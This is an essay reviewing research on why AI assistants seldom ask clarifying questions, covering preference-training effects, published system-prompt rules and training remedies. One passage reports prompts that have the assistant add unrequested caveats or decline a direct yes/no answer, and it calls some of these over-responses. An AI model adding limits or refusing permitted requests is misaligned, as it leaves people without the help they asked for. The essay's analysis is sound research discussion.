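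The figures for acknowledgments probably exaggerate the gap. A message counted only if acknowledging was its sole purpose, so "I see" qualified and "I see. Have you tried talking to them?" did not. A model that always continues past "I see" will score badly, however well it shows that it has understood. This is still a difference in conversational style, but it reflects length as much as grounding.

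A model could ask questions constantly but always at the wrong moment, so Shaikh and colleagues also used kappa to measure whether the model performed an act at the same points as the human. Kappa averaged about 0.11 for follow-up questions and acknowledgments, and almost exactly zero for clarifying questions. Between people, it averaged about 0.37 on the emotional support conversations. Even people often disagree about when to ask, but GPT-3.5 agreed with them much less than they agreed with each other.

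One of the researchers then read 160 cases in which a human supporter had performed a grounding act and the model hadn't. The model had missed a chance to show empathy in about 44% of them, failed to ask a follow-up question in about 39%, and failed to ask a clarifying question in only about 17%. Most of the "grounding gap" in emotional support therefore comes from failing to show interest or sympathy, and much less of it from failing to check what somebody meant.

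### Following one model through training

To find out where the gap came from, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, in the usual two stages. They first fine-tuned it on example conversations from UltraChat, then applied preference optimisation with UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset in which a model rather than a person judged the replies. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage and had every version write messages for the emotional support conversations.

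Fine-tuning on examples had no clear effect on agreement with the human supporters, but agreement fell during preference optimisation. The correlation between the amount of training and agreement was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgments. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation erodes grounding. The rates at which the model performed each act show a less clear pattern.

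| | People | Mistral after fine-tuning on examples | Mistral after preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgments | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Agreement on follow-up questions | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Agreement on acknowledgments | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Agreement on clarifying questions | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

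Follow-up questions became rarer, but acknowledgments rose well above the human rate and clarifying questions doubled. The doubling means little, because the percentages imply about 860 messages, so the model went from roughly four clarifying questions to eight. Still, these figures don't show that preference optimisation made the model clarify less. Preference optimisation seems to have made follow-up questions rarer and put all three acts in less suitable places.

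The drops in agreement between the last two columns are small compared with their margins of error. The evidence for a real decline is that agreement fell steadily over ten versions of the model, but all ten came from a single training run. Shaikh and colleagues also began preference optimisation from the version with the highest agreement. That version's score may have been partly luck, in which case agreement would probably have fallen afterwards anyway. But luck would explain only one drop at the start, and they report a continuing decline.

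The preference data may be one reason. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the dispreferred ones, so a reply containing a question was preferred about 43% of the time. In the previous section's invented example, full optimisation greatly magnified an equally slight preference for length.

Mistral's follow-up questions fell by only a fifth. Training may have stopped well short of the optimum, or the judge may not have penalized questions as such. Shaikh and colleagues searched for replies containing any question, which would include rhetorical questions and closing offers. A poor reply that happened to contain a question might have lost for some other reason. Showing that the judge penalized clarifying questions would require comparing pairs of replies to incomplete requests, where one reply asks a sensible question and the other guesses.

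Tests on versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human preferences make the result a little less dependent on Mistral and UltraFeedback. Grounding acts became 7% less frequent with one common training method and 12% less frequent with another, while agreement with human supporters fell by 39% and 42.5%. The loss of agreement therefore isn't unique to models trained on synthetic judgements. However, both models are small and old by current standards, and the test conversations were all emotional support, unlike most requests used in training.

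### What was there before preference optimisation

Most of Mistral's shortage of clarifying questions existed before preference optimisation. After fine-tuning on examples alone, the model asked clarifying questions in 0.5% of messages, compared with 3.1% for people. For follow-up questions, preference optimisation accounts for about a third of the final gap between the model and people.

The rival explanation is that models learn to answer during pretraining. In much of the pretraining text, such as textbooks and FAQ pages, answers directly follow questions. John Hewitt and colleagues reported in 2024 that a pretrained model learns to follow instructions even when it is trained further on answers alone, without the requests. This suggests that pretraining has already taught the model to connect requests with answers, and that later training mostly brings out this habit.

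OpenAI's older models partly fit this explanation. In the emotional support conversations, GPT-3.5 Instruct, which OpenAI trained with an earlier procedure, asked follow-up questions in 29% of its messages. That is about the human rate and nearly three times the rate of the GPT-3.5 model in ChatGPT. But GPT-3.5 Instruct asked a clarifying question in only 0.1% of its messages, or about once in total. Training seems to strongly affect how often models ask follow-up questions. Clarifying questions were rare in every model, which suggests a shared cause.

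The habit of answering without asking need not come from pretraining. Pretraining text also contains interviews, forum threads and scripts in which people ask what someone meant, and a pretrained model continuing such a transcript might well do the same. Shaikh and colleagues didn't test Mistral before fine-tuning, and the first version they saved had already been through a tenth of it. The assistant asked a question in only about 12% of the UltraChat examples used for fine-tuning. If the model learned the habit from the first few thousand of these, the later versions would show no trend, just as they would if the habit came from pretraining. Running the same conversations through Mistral before fine-tuning would help to separate the two explanations.

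A June 2026 study shows how much training after pretraining can change how a model converses, though it doesn't measure questions. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four models built on the same pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied verbosity and uncertainty.) One was Meta's assistant, two came from a public project called Tülu, and DeepSeek trained the fourth on its reasoning model's output. Each model replied to forum posts and then to the other models' replies.

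The researchers counted replies that contained hedging words, such as "perhaps" or "might". When replying to the same partner, Meta's model hedged 11 to 20 percentage points more often than the Tülu models. The DeepSeek model hedged in 34% of replies to a copy of itself but in 16% of replies to a Tülu model. This 18-point difference was larger than any that Zhang and colleagues found in a similar comparison of models from four companies and projects.

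Training after pretraining can therefore produce large differences between models that start out identical, so a habit present after pretraining may not survive. The study can't show which part of the training matters, because each recipe combines its own data, methods and formatting, and the main comparison included neither the untouched Llama model nor one trained only on examples. The two Tülu models, which differed in their final stage of training, hedged at nearly the same rate.

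Hedging is also a poor substitute for asking. A model that writes "perhaps you mean the flat" and carries on has expressed doubt without letting the user clarify first. The word lists included one ordinary clarifying question, "what do you mean", but counted it as a sign that the model was challenging its partner. The models were also replying to other models on a forum, where nobody had a task for them. Counting clarifying questions under the same four recipes, but with incomplete requests from users, would give much more direct evidence.

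### Written rules about asking

Developers can also discourage questions through written instructions. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and the software developer Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, notes that no other major lab does. The April 2026 version added a section on acting versus clarifying, which tells Claude that when minor details are missing, people typically want "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first" (Anthropic, *System Prompts*, 2026). Claude is told to ask first only if the request is otherwise "genuinely unanswerable", as when it refers to an attachment that isn't there. If a search or the user's calendar could supply the missing fact, Claude should check there before asking.

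The rule about minor details is easy to defend, because a request missing only a minor detail usually has one reading likely enough to justify a guess. The rule about unanswerable requests is much stricter. "How do I get my deposit back?" is answerable, even when a guess at which deposit the user means will probably be wrong. A question would save the user effort in many cases between these two extremes, but Anthropic's wording steers Claude away from asking.

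The prompt for Claude Opus 5, dated 9 November 2026, similarly states that Claude avoids asking more than one question per reply and tries to address "even an ambiguous query" before asking for clarification (Anthropic, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Answering first commits the assistant to a reading the user hasn't confirmed, and the experiments by Laban and colleagues suggest that models have trouble dropping their early answers. The limit of one question may also be stricter than users need, since the people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues found it little trouble to answer two.

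The same prompt makes an exception for doses of over-the-counter medicine for children. If a user asks about a dose and gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude should ask for both, but only if the user has said explicitly that the medicine is for a child. A small error could harm a toddler, so Horvitz's rule favours asking here even if a guess would probably be right.

Anthropic sometimes discourages questions for reasons other than saving the user effort. If Claude suspects that someone is in a mental health crisis, it should express concern and offer resources instead of asking questions to assess the person's safety. *Grounding Gaps* opens with an almost opposite example, in which a health professional must ask clarifying questions at any sign of risk. The two positions may be compatible, because a chatbot can't follow up on the answers as a professional can. But if a study scored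 Claude against human supporters, the missing questions would count as a failure of grounding.

*Claude's constitution*, a longer Anthropic document written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, says Claude should not assume too much about what users "really" want and should request clarification when a request is truly ambiguous. This is in tension with the instruction to attempt an ambiguous query first. Claude could follow both by answering first and then asking, but a user who reads only the constitution would probably expect Claude to ask before starting work.

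OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. The first edition, from 2024, included the heading "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", which the blogger Zvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By February 2025 the heading was "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The newer heading is better in one respect, because it includes the option of stating a guess without stopping to ask.

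In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) also discusses asking questions to prevent harm. Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". This wording leaves the decision about when to ask to the model and its training. OpenAI has since revised the document. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the most recent revision, on 29 October 2026, added guidance on human intent and other subjects.

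### Written rules about length

Anthropic's instructions mostly ask for short answers, despite its models' reputation for long ones. The April 2026 prompt added a line telling Claude to keep replies focused and concise to avoid overwhelming people. The September prompt for Fable 5.1 and the November prompt for Opus 5 both ask for brief replies, with short caveats and a high-level summary unless the user wants depth. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) adds that Claude can spread an answer over several turns rather than "cram everything into one output". People in Clark and Schaefer's transcripts proceed in a similar way, a piece at a time.

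In the April prompt, Anthropic also tells Claude to finish what it starts and cover every part of a question. This could easily encourage long replies, and Anthropic seems to have foreseen the problem, because it adds that one line can be a complete answer. The same tension appears in a heading from OpenAI's 2024 edition, "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". Either document could reinforce a preference for length that a model has learned in training.

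Some additions are deliberate on Anthropic's part. When a user asks for a persuasive essay, the Opus 5 prompt has Claude end with opposing perspectives or disputes about the evidence, even if it agrees with the essay. A student preparing for a debate may not need these. Claude should also mention that it isn't a lawyer or financial adviser when it answers legal and financial questions. If a user wants a yes or no on a contested political matter, Claude may decline and give a nuanced answer instead. At least some of these replies would be over-responses by the definition in the 2025 study of chat logs, but Anthropic has evidently decided that in these cases the risk of misleading someone matters more than giving only what the user asked for.

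### Closing offers

Anthropic's prompts contain fewer rules about closing offers. Claude shouldn't try to get another message from a user who has indicated that they are ready to stop, but the prompts don't otherwise forbid ending a reply with an offer. The Fable 5.1 prompt lets Claude mention that it has more to add. When a user asks a factual question about suicide or self-harm, the prompts require Claude to end by noting that it can help find support if the user is personally affected.

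In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison asked Fable 5.1 for a birthday banner and got a picture of an axolotl on a skateboard. The reply ended, "Want me to swap in his name or age", followed by another suggestion about the colours. Willison's comparison of prompts, which a GPT model summarised, also found that Anthropic had dropped earlier rules telling Claude not to invite people to continue the conversation or repeat that it was willing to talk. The summary describes them as rules against dependency, so they probably concerned emotional conversations more than requests like this one.

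Such an offer is an improvement if it replaces an extra banner that the assistant would otherwise have drawn, and this may be the purpose of the Fable 5.1 instruction to hold some material back. But the assistant still didn't ask for the child's name before drawing, when knowing it would have been more useful than afterward.

### Whether the rules cause the behaviour

Anthropic says its published system prompts apply to its apps but not to its API. Borisov and colleagues ran YapBench without any system prompt, and the models still wrote a great deal in reply to "42". When models write long replies and seldom ask questions in tests without a system prompt, those habits must come from the models themselves. A system prompt can still strengthen them in an app.

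The prompt's instructions may be a response to the model's habits. Writing about Claude 4, Willison suggested that one can often read a system prompt as a list of things the model did before it was told to stop. Breunig (2025) compared several Claude prompts and describes a cycle in which Anthropic corrects unwanted behaviour first in the prompt and then in the training of the next model. If so, the repeated requests for brevity are good evidence that Anthropic doesn't want long replies and hasn't yet trained them away.

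By the same reasoning, the new section on acting versus clarifying suggests that Claude had been asking too many questions, which is surprising given the model family's low ask rates. It may have been asking the wrong questions. On VagueBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked about as often when a request lacked only its goal as when it lacked nearly everything, so some of its questions probably annoyed people who had already given enough information. Telling the model to ask less would reduce those complaints, but it would also suppress useful questions unless the model learned to distinguish them from unnecessary ones. The section may also have been more about tool use, since half of it concerns looking things up.

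The published rules are also incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't publish the descriptions of how Claude should use its tools. When Willison asked Claude to list its tools in April 2026, the first was "ask_user_input_v0". An app with a tool for questioning users presumably has instructions about when to use it, and these could soften the published rules or make them stricter.

AI assistants thus ask few questions before ordinary tasks partly by design, at least at Anthropic, which has written that it prefers its models to attempt the task. OpenAI does not intend its models to guess silently, if its 2025 heading about stating assumptions still reflects what the company wants. Yet GPT-5.4 did so most of the time when Wen and colleagues had it write reports on questions stripped of every removable detail. Some of those guesses may have been safe enough to leave unstated, but a reader of the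 report couldn't have known which.

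## Attempts to make models ask, and what they show about the cause

A model that answers without asking may be unable to write a useful question or unable to tell when one is needed. Or it may be able to do both, but have learned in training to answer anyway. Researchers have tried to change the behaviour with prompts and with further training, and each attempt helps distinguish between these explanations. If a small change makes a model ask good questions at the right moments, the model probably already had the ability.

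### Permission to ask

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the system prompt. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* first ran VagueBench, its set of real queries with information removed, with a prompt that said only "You are a helpful assistant." It then added, "When you think it is necessary, you may ask the user a question," and a limit of one question at a time. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B asked before answering, with this prompt and with the paper's other remedies.

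| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asked, complete queries | Asked, intent-vague | Asked, fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Permission to ask | 42.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 56.4% | 58.8% | 62.4% |
| Fine-tuned on good dialogues | 6.4% | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| DialogGRPO | 5.2% | 88.4% | 91.2% |

The new sentence only permits questions, yet the ask rate rose more than twentyfold. So the model could already write questions but rarely did, much like the small Llama model that began to ask when instructed to in the RIFTS experiment. But with the new sentence, the model asked slightly more often about complete queries than about intent-vague ones. It asked without judging whether anything was missing, and its questions were unnecessary on two in five complete queries. Uncertainty of Thoughts, which spends extra computation on choosing questions,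 had the same problem.

The prompted model's questions were also poor. On intent-vague queries, each question recovered 0.22 missing items on average, compared with 0.76 after the most successful training. The researchers conclude that the pretrained model could already ask questions and that later training suppressed this ability. But they tested a finished assistant, so their result doesn't show what the model could do right after pretraining. It shows only that the prompt got the assistant to ask questions, though not good ones.

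### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Ordinary preference optimisation gives a clarifying question no credit for the better answer that comes later. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, kept the training method but changed how they labelled the comparisons. (This is a third team whose first author is called Zhang.)

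Suppose three users ask "Who played Annie?" and each means a different film. The procedure would go as follows.

1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For each clarifying question, three simulated users reply, one for each film.
3. A model reads each reply and answers the original question.
4. Each candidate's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. Naming one actress straight away scores one-third, while "Which film do you mean?" can score 1.
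5. Training makes the higher-scoring candidate in each pair more likely.

If all the users mean the same film, a direct answer and a question can both score 1. The direct answer then wins the tie, because it saves the user a turn.

The first experiment compared models that always asked, so it tested the quality of their questions. Llama 3 8B scored 24.8 out of 100 when it answered directly and 31.5 when it had learned to ask from examples. Its score was 30.9 after further training with an existing reward model, which scores single replies, and 36.5 after training with the new labels. With two other base models, training with the new labels also scored more than four points higher than training with the existing reward model.

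This suggests that scoring single replies teaches a model little about which questions help. However, the new labels used the correct answers to questions of this kind, while the existing reward model was trained on general chat data, so some of the advantage may come from more relevant data rather than from looking a turn ahead.

In the second experiment, the model could choose whether to ask. The new labels raised Llama 2's ask rate from 12% to 56%, but it was barely better than chance at choosing when to ask. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same ask rate. It did better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly, with 61.9% against 55.4% for random choice.

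The simulated users also had an advantage over real ones, because Zhang and colleagues gave them the correct answer. Asking raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions from 25 to 38, although those questions had nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help in general, but a more likely reason is that the simulated users gave hints. Replies containing the answer didn't count, but a hint could still narrow down the possibilities. A real person who wants to know who played Annie couldn't give such a hint, because they don't know the answer.

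### Rewarding a turn by the rest of the conversation

*CollabLLM* (2025) extends the same idea to longer conversations. During training, the system simulates how a conversation with a user might continue after a possible reply, and uses these simulations to estimate how much the reply contributes in the long run. Training then favours replies with high estimates. A question about who will read a document can therefore get a high estimate if it leads to a better draft several turns later.

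The trained models did 18.5% better on the tasks than the baselines, and model judges rated their interactivity 46.3% higher. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time people spent fell by 10.4%. Results from real users are rare in this field, and these suggest that a model can consider later turns without taking more of people's time.

But clarifying questions may account for little of the improvement. On VagueBench, the public CollabLLM model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, asked first on only 3.2% of intent-vague queries and 4.4% of fully vague ones. The VagueBench paper notes that the model's training focused on tasks such as editing documents, coding and maths, so the habit may not have carried over to general requests. The model may also have learned to offer a draft and then ask for comments, which VagueBench counts as an answer.

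CollabLLM's answers to intent-vague queries still improved, scoring 0.59 out of 1 on VagueBench's measure of answer quality, up from 0.50 for the original Llama model. The same Llama model trained with DialogGRPO scored 0.61 but asked questions roughly 24 times as often. Questions made a clear difference only on the fully vague queries, where DialogGRPO scored 0.49 and CollabLLM 0.37. This supports the earlier suspicion that a good guess is often enough when a request leaves out only the user's goal.

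### Mapping the conversation in advance

The VagueBench researchers developed DialogGRPO, a training method that scores each question separately, so that a good question in a poor conversation still gets credit. For the earlier query "Palo Alto Japanese food", a good question might be about a missing detail, such as the area, the budget or whether the user wants a private room.

1. A separate model, which can see the missing details, proposes several questions. A simulated user answers each one.
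2. Every useful answer leads to a new state, defined by what the assistant now knows. Asking about the area and then the budget leads to the same state as asking in the opposite order, so the two paths merge. The result is a map of possible conversations.
3. Each question receives a score for the details it recovers immediately, up to a cap, plus the average value of the conversations that could follow. That value is the final answer's match with the full request, minus a small charge for each turn.
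4. Training compares questions asked from the same state and makes the better ones more likely.

A question about spiciness would get a reply such as "you decide for me" and score below the average for that state. The map is complete before training starts, so training doesn't require a simulated user.

The trained model asked clarifying questions on 88% of intent-vague queries and 91% of fully vague ones, but on only 5% of complete ones. Its scores on six tests of coding, maths and general knowledge were as good as before training or slightly better.

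The scoring caused only a small part of the change in ask rate. Fine-tuning the model just to imitate the best conversations on the map gave ask rates of 82% and 86%, compared with 6% on complete queries. The model probably learned when to stop asking from examples that ended in an answer. The researchers instead attribute the low ask rate on complete queries to the scoring, which they say suppresses questions when none would gain much. But their published formula gives every candidate question a positive weight, and imitation alone produced nearly the same low rate.

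It is less clear how well the model judges requests from other sources. A language model had shortened all the vague queries used in training and testing, so the trained model may partly have learned to recognise that style. On the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, which it had not seen in training, it asked only 16% of the time, up from 1%. The published scores imply that about two-thirds of the AmbigQA items it asked about were ambiguous. If 60% of all the items were ambiguous, as in the mix that Zhang and colleagues used, the model also asked on roughly 11% or 12% of the clear ones. Its rates for vague and clear requests on VagueBench were much further apart, at 88% and 5%.

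### Training that goes too far

A reward for asking can produce a model that asks too much. For Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, a conversation normally lasted up to three turns, and the last had to be an answer. (They are not the Zhao and colleagues who studied length bias.) They trained a small Qwen model with these rewards for every turn before the last:

| What the model did | Reward |
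|---|---|
| Gave an answer | −2.0 |
| Asked about nothing that was missing | −0.8 |
| Asked about some of the missing items | 0.8 |
| Asked about all of them | 1.0 |

A correct final answer scored +1 and a wrong one −1. Taken literally, these rules penalize a model for answering on the second turn even if the reply to its first question gave it everything it needed.

Accuracy on requests with missing information rose from 33% to 62%. Among conversations in which the model gave an answer, the share where it had first obtained every missing item rose from 21% to 68%. Unnecessary questions remained rare on these requests, at 3% of conversations. But Zhao and colleagues also trained a second version to correct users' false claims, and in 46% of conversations about such claims, it kept asking questions after everything was settled. The untrained model did so in under 1%.

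Both versions also began to ask clarifying questions when requests were already clear. On a separate set of clear tasks, the untrained model always answered directly, while the trained versions did so 62.5% and 50% of the time. Every published rate for these tasks is a multiple of 12.5%, so there may have been only eight tasks. The 46% figure is much better evidence of over-asking because it comes from 400 conversations.

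*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses separate rewards for the decision to ask and the usefulness of the question. When the researchers removed the first reward, the model asked less often about ambiguous queries, and roughly twice as many of its attempts at clarification failed. In a typical failure, the model wrote a question and then answered it without waiting for the user. Removing the second reward had little effect on when the model asked but made its final answers worse. This suggests that, at least in this experiment, deciding when to ask was partly a separate skill from choosing a useful question.

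### Patience and stopping too soon

Users may not answer every question, so an assistant should ask the important ones first. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) studied this with image generation in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 details and had Qwen3-8B question a simulated user before writing its own description. The reward was the share of hidden details that the model's description contained.

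One version of the model trained with a patient user, who answered as many questions as there were hidden details. The other trained with an impatient user, who could stop at any point and answered about two-thirds of them on average.

| Hidden details recovered | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
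| One question per hidden detail, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| One question per hidden detail, impatient user | – | 69.1% | 65.9% |

Without questions, the trained models did little or no better than the untrained one, so their advantage came from their questions. Making a model ask isn't enough if its questions are bad. The untrained model had to ask as many questions as the trained ones, but they raised its score by only 13 points.

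Training with impatient users brought no clear benefit, even when the test users were impatient too. Both trained models also stopped too soon when they could decide how many questions to ask, and recovered 7.2 to 13.3 percentage points fewer details than when the number was fixed. The number had always been fixed during training, so they had never practised deciding when to stop. Learning to ask better questions didn't teach them this skill, but models may still be able to learn it.

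Pranav and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 76 people. Each participant looked at a picture, described it to the assistant, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The assistant then produced an image meant to match the original.

| Average per image | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
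| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in image similarity | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions, finished sooner and got a closer match. The gain in similarity nearly doubled, though both gains are small and may be hard to see. Both assistants kept asking until the participant stopped them, so the study shows the value of better questions but doesn't compare asking with answering right away.

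The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. The training limited the number of questions but not their length, so a model could get more details by packing several questions into one. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) prevents this when training a coding model by limiting the average number of questions per conversation and counting each question separately, even when several arrive in one message.

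People also stopped sooner when the questions were better, perhaps because they felt they had said enough. The simulated impatient user stopped at random, however good the questions were, which may be one reason training with it didn't help.

### Whether models weigh the cost of asking

Horvitz's rule is that an assistant should ask only when the expected benefit exceeds the burden on the user. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds this tradeoff into the scoring of its benchmark, RegretBench. A model earns 1 point for identifying what the user meant and loses points for every token it writes and for redundant or unhelpful questions. Regret is the difference between the model's score and that of a reference planner, a program given the possible meanings and the facts that distinguish them.

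| Model | Found the right meaning | Question turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| GPT 4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 |
| K2-V2 | 39% | 0.002 | 0.27 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 |

GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning about equally often, but Llama took nearly twice as many turns. Even the best two models improved on answering immediately by less than half as much as the planner did. Most models asked roughly one question per conversation, far more than on VagueBench. Ta and colleagues kept only requests whose ambiguity was visible in the wording, and the test setup may have made models more likely to ask.

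K2-Think V2's questions explain little of its score, although it looks like an extreme case of over-asking. It took about twice as many turns as Llama 4 Scout, but its token cost was about 20 times as high. Most of its loss therefore comes from how much it wrote per turn, which may include reasoning that a user would not have to read.

Ta and colleagues also simulated users who gave vague or contradictory replies. Qwen 3.5 Flash went from 1.1 question turns with cooperative users to 2.0 with vague ones and 2.3 with contradictory ones, while its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. Asking again after a vague reply is reasonable, but at some point a model should conclude that asking the same user another question isn't worthwhile. The penalty for asking a question was the same throughout, so the benchmark can't show whether models would respond to a change in the penalty.

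You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, did vary the price. Their models could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or consult an expert whose accuracy the prompt stated. A correct answer earned 1 point from either source, but consulting could cost a fee and a charge for waiting. The model should therefore consult only if

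its own chance of being right < the expert's accuracy − the fee − the waiting charge.

At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert scored at most −0.5, even when the expert was correct. A model that answered alone could not score below 0. All seven models in the main experiment still consulted the expert, in 21% to 94% of cases. In a wider comparison of 46 models at the same penalty, 16 clearly consulted the expert more than half the time, though others rarely did.

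The models consulted the expert more often when they were less confident, but they largely ignored the other terms in the formula. When help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased consultation by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. Introducing a small charge even made four of the models consult more.

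Poor arithmetic may have been part of the problem. On a separate numerical task, the models picked the better option 59% to 69% of the time when they had to work out the expected scores, and 83% to nearly 100% of the time when the prompt supplied them. Fine-tuning reduced the points lost through bad decisions by 59% to 87%, but it also made the models less consistent across situations where consulting had exactly the same value.

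Consulting an expert differs from asking users what they meant, because the expert supplies an answer and the prompt listed consultation as one of five numbered options. But the result is evidence against the idea that models are generally reluctant to seek help. They may seek too much help when the prompt offers it and too little when the prompt doesn't mention it, which would also explain why one sentence of permission had such a large effect on VagueBench.

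Developers can move part of the decision outside the model. You et al. found that when a separate program applied the formula, scores were 0.18 to 0.27 points per question higher than when the models made their own choices. The program did about as well with a single overall accuracy figure for each model as with the model's confidence on each question.

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of a question during training by running a simulated conversation several times from the same point, sometimes asking the question and sometimes letting the assistant continue as it otherwise would. The question's value is the difference in the average result. In the paper's example, an assistant has to choose between two flights on the same airline. Asking when the user has to arrive would help with the choice, but asking which airline the user prefers would only reveal something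 about the user.

DialogGRPO rewards a model partly for recovering missing details, so it could give credit for a question like the one about the airline if the original request had mentioned a preference, while CLEAT would give it none. A small Qwen model trained with CLEAT scored 64% on a travel task, compared with 50% for the best alternative. The model also judged correctly whether an instruction was missing something in 84% of cases, up from 66% before training. All of CLEAT's users were simulated.

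### Users who always know what they want

The simulated user in VagueBench answers whenever a question matches a missing detail, never misunderstands and never leaves the conversation, so the researchers accept that their results are probably an upper limit. Real people can be much less helpful. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, participants left out symptoms that they had in front of them.

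Most of these methods also assume that the user's preferences exist before the conversation starts and don't change. The participants who described pictures, for example, could look at the target throughout. But someone choosing a restaurant may not decide that a private room matters until they see that one is available.

Clarifying questions can also request personal information that barely affects the reply. The VagueBench researchers illustrate their method with a conversation in which a user asks for short-term stocks for the following Monday. The trained model asks what kind of help the user wants, how much risk they will accept, and whether they are a private investor. It then recommends leading companies in popular sectors and says that compliance rules prevent it from naming any stocks. The user has disclosed something about their finances and received advice that would have suited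 almost anyone. If people also check a reply less carefully after answering questions about it, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, they may not notice how little their answers affected it.

VagueBench recognises this danger and recommends that developers restrict what a model may ask about and let users decline to answer. Its training gives credit only for details that were in the original request. But a request can include details that aren't necessary for a good answer, so the credit rule doesn't by itself stop a model from asking for more than it needs.

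### From a remedy to a cause

The prompting results rule out the simplest explanation, that models can't write clarifying questions, but they don't show that training suppressed a well-developed skill. The prompted model on VagueBench asked at the wrong times, and the untrained model in the image study asked questions that recovered little information. If a model's questions are that weak, people who compare replies may be right to prefer its direct answers. Training on their choices would discourage questions even if they considered how the conversation would go over the next several turns.

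Rewards based on later turns worked, which fits Herlihy and colleagues' account that scoring one reply at a time discourages questions. But a new reward can change a habit whatever caused it. Fine-tuning on examples worked nearly as well on VagueBench, and that result fits equally well with the idea that assistants' training examples contain too few good questions. Zhang and colleagues trained base models that had not been through preference optimisation, so there was no habit from that stage to undo.

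A direct test would be to train two copies of the same assistant on people's choices between the same pairs of replies, each pair made up of a clarifying question and a direct answer. For one copy, people would choose after seeing only the two replies. For the other, they would choose after seeing how each conversation ended. If only the first copy stopped asking questions, scoring single replies would be a cause of the behaviour. If both stopped, the quality of the questions would be the more likely cause.
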